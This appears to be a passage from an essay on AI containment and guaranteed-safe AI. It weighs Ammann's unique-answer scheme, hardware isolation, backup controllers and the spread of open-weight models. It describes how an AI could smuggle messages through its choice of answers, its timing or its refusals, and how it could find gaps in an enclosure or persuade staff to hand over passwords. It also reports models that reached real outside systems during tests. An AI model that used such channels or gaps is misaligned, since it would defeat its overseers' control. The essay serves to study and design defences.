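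Restricting the AI to true statements helps more. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that instructing a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories. But the AI still chooses which true statements to make, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten facts from a list of 100.

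### Answers that leave no choice

Nora Ammann's reply is to remove the AI's choice between correct answers. The system would release an answer only with proofs that it is correct and that no other answer is. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so it would have at most one bit of influence per question and could not hide a message in its choice between equally good answers.

If a question has k acceptable answers and the AI may also decline, its choice carries at most

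log₂(k + 1)

bits. With one acceptable answer, that is one bit. A free reply of 294 words, the average in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, could carry about 2,900 bits even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words.

The limit holds only if the AI has no other choices to make. If it could also choose which second of a minute to answer in, it would have 61 options, or almost six bits, so the system should release every answer at a fixed time. The bits also add up, so an AI asked 1,000 questions a day could send up to 1,000 bits a day by choosing which ones to decline. If the operators shut it down before it could decline more than ten, the total would be at most about 78 bits.

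Requiring a unique answer suits tasks in which the question determines the answer. For example, a whole number has only one set of prime factors, and requiring a fixed order leaves the AI no choice in how to list them. A mathematical statement can have many proofs, but a computer can check whichever one the AI finds and show people only whether it is valid. Scheduling power stations qualifies if the AI must return the cheapest safe schedule and there is a rule for breaking ties. However, proving that no cheaper safe schedule exists can be much harder than proving that one schedule is safe.

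Writing an essay, giving medical advice and most engineering design tasks have many acceptable answers. For such tasks, Ammann suggests instead limiting how much choice the AI has. If engineers approved 16 bridge designs in advance and the AI could only pick one or decline, its choice would carry about four bits of information. That is too little to convey an argument, but the engineers would have to do much of the design work themselves.

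The proof also depends on the definition of a correct answer. If the specification for the power schedule leaves out a weak transmission line, the unique cheapest schedule may overload that line. One critic asked Ammann what share of economically valuable work AI could do if it were limited to tasks with provably correct and unique answers. The share is probably small, since clients usually pay for work that several people could do well in different ways.

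### An agent that looks for gaps

A hole in a fence does no harm if the robot never reaches it. A capable agent tries many routes to finish its task, so it may well find the hole. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on four incidents in which its models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected.

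Anthropic believes isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But the company considers secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers, since the model should also behave well when the other layers fail. Telling a model that it has no connection doesn't disconnect it, so someone has to remove the connection and then test that it is gone.

A false assumption in a safety argument is more likely to matter when the agent can search. Suppose an enclosure relies on 1,000 assumptions, and each has a 99.99 percent chance of being true. The chance that at least one is false is about 10 percent. With a robot arm, a false assumption might matter only if somebody stood in the wrong place at the wrong time. An agent that searches may find the same gap on its first day. The cautious bound for the fenced robot, which counted every false assumption as an injury, is therefore much less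 pessimistic for a capable agent.

If the enclosure relied on 20 assumptions instead of 1,000, the chance of a gap would fall to 0.2 percent. This favours simple physical limits. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes safety bounds that hardware enforces whatever state the software is in. For example, a computer with no network hardware stays offline even if its software is misconfigured. But staff still have to move data in and out, and they may bypass the isolation if it slows them down, as factory workers do with interlocks.

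Ammann also describes a design with two controllers, which needs proofs only over short periods. The advanced AI stays in charge only while a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety. Suppose a tank must not exceed 100 °C, the AI can raise its temperature by at most 2 degrees between checks, and the tank warms by at most 8 degrees after the backup takes over. The AI may then keep control as long as the tank is at 90 °C or below at each check, and nobody has to predict the AI's behavior beyond the next check.

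This works for a tank because the backup controller can cool it, but it can't retrieve data or a copy of the AI that has already left the building.

### The value outside the enclosure

A well-built enclosure is of limited use if most of the work lies outside it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program-testing library, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

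In a later reply to Ammann, he complained that advocates describe well-understood closed domains when they argue that guaranteed safe AI is feasible, but point to current and near-future AI in general when they argue that it is important. He conceded that different people often make the two arguments. The complaint is fair when someone cites a grid controller as evidence that a general assistant can have a safety guarantee.

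He also said that monitoring a running system would be pointless if anyone really believed they had a guarantee. This objection is weaker, because a monitor checks whether the guarantee's assumptions still hold, just as a gate switch checks that the gate in a robot's fence is closed.

Andrew Dickson, another critic, explains further why the physical world is hard to model. Engineers formally checked the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proof covered only faults inside the program. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from about 50 to 40 percent.

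Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed starting measurements. Google's map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at the same level of detail would take up 1.4 million petabytes.

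Ammann replies that a model can be useful without being exact, as the range of demand was in the grid example. It only has to be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it covers everything that could happen. For the virus, she proposes comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus into a cell. If the virus had ten proteins and human cells had 3,000 on their surfaces, the check would take 30,000 comparisons and wouldn't require simulating a body. She accepts that the full scheme is beyond current abilities and that the check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

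Her example addresses a narrower question than Dickson's, because a sequence that cannot help a virus enter a cell might still encode a poison. Young argues that any specification of a concept as ambiguous as "harm" is bound to be incomplete. Ammann's approach lists particular states that the system must not enter instead of defining harm in general, so the guarantee covers only those states.

A sound model can also be too cautious to be useful, and Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can do much better for the systems that matter. For example, a model of a street might assume that anyone could step out from behind a parked van, one metre from a driverless car's path, at 2 metres per second. The car would then have half a second to stop. If it reacts in a tenth of a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it can travel at no more than about 12 km/h, which few people would accept.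 A railing along the pavement would stop people from stepping out there, so the model could assume a narrower range of behaviour, remain sound and allow a higher speed.

Ammann excludes chatbots from her approach and expects its greatest strategic value to come from protecting critical infrastructure. That partly answers Hatfield-Dodds, because a verified water-control system would resist attacks by general AI even if nobody could verify the AI itself. But verifying the system would not stop the AI from persuading an employee to hand over a password.

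Dickson also doubted that advances in AI would help much with this kind of modelling before it was too late. For software proofs, that doubt is now outdated. In her reply, Ammann pointed to AI systems whose success on a benchmark of mathematical proofs had risen from 26 to 63 percent in a year, and AI has since proved security properties of more than 100 existing software libraries. His doubts about modelling the physical world have held up better, because faster proofs do not supply the missing measurements.

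### Models that anyone can run

Hatfield-Dodds thinks that restricting AI to the role of a tool is unstable, because a user can turn the tool into an agent by asking it in a loop for the best next action, written as commands for a robot. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can try to prevent this, but it can't once it publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open-weight models as those whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Whoever downloads a copy decides whether to put a verifier around it.

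Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on December 3, 2026, using an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Score | Days since a closed model first reached that score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (best closed model) | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open-weight model) | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo (best US open-weight model) | 323 | 177 |

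Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap could be larger. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average gap at about four months. It also reports that eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, had open weights in August. Mozilla campaigns for open software, and OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all users, but people clearly use open-weight models for a lot of work.

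US policy on open weights changed repeatedly in 2026. On August 5, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt from the government's voluntary reviews. Eight days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful ones. By late August the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026), but Mozilla says that Washington decided against it. In October the review framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders could not be sure which models it covered.

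One reply is to secure the targets of an attack instead of confining the AI. ARIA turned to cybersecurity partly for this reason. A verified controller at a power station keeps its proved properties whether the attacker uses a closed model, a downloaded one or no AI at all. A company that makes DNA to order can check each sequence without knowing who designed it.

Partial coverage is less effective against people who look for a way around a restriction than against accidents. Platform doors at 19 of a city's 20 stations still prevent most accidental falls, but if only 19 of 20 DNA companies check their orders, someone they refuse can go to the twentieth.

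Competition creates a similar problem among companies that sell access to closed models. Even the strongest models completed fewer tasks under CaMeL's restrictions, for example, and a company that adopts such restrictions may lose customers to one that does not. Ammann hopes that proofs will make agreements easier, because rivals could verify each other's compliance without trusting each other or revealing much about their systems. But a proof can only show that a system obeys a rule, and the companies or their governments still have to agree on that rule.

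### What engineering can and cannot fix

Better engineering could remove most accidental gaps. Laboratories can leave out network hardware, rely on fewer assumptions and test the isolation before every run. Engineers can also nearly eliminate the AI's influence on its readers when each question has one provable answer. In other cases, they can reduce that influence by limiting answers to a short menu and releasing them at fixed times. Models of the physical world will improve more slowly because they depend on measurements as well as proofs.

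When an AI gives open-ended advice, safety depends more on how an organisation divides authority. A laboratory could require a second person, who has never talked to the AI, to approve any new connection. Managers also have to keep the isolation in place when a deadline makes it inconvenient.

No single laboratory can control what other developers publish or sell. That takes laws or agreements, and there is little time to make them. If governments agreed today to confine models as capable as Claude Fable 5.2 to closed settings, and open-weight developers kept up their recent pace, anyone could download a comparable model within about three to six months.
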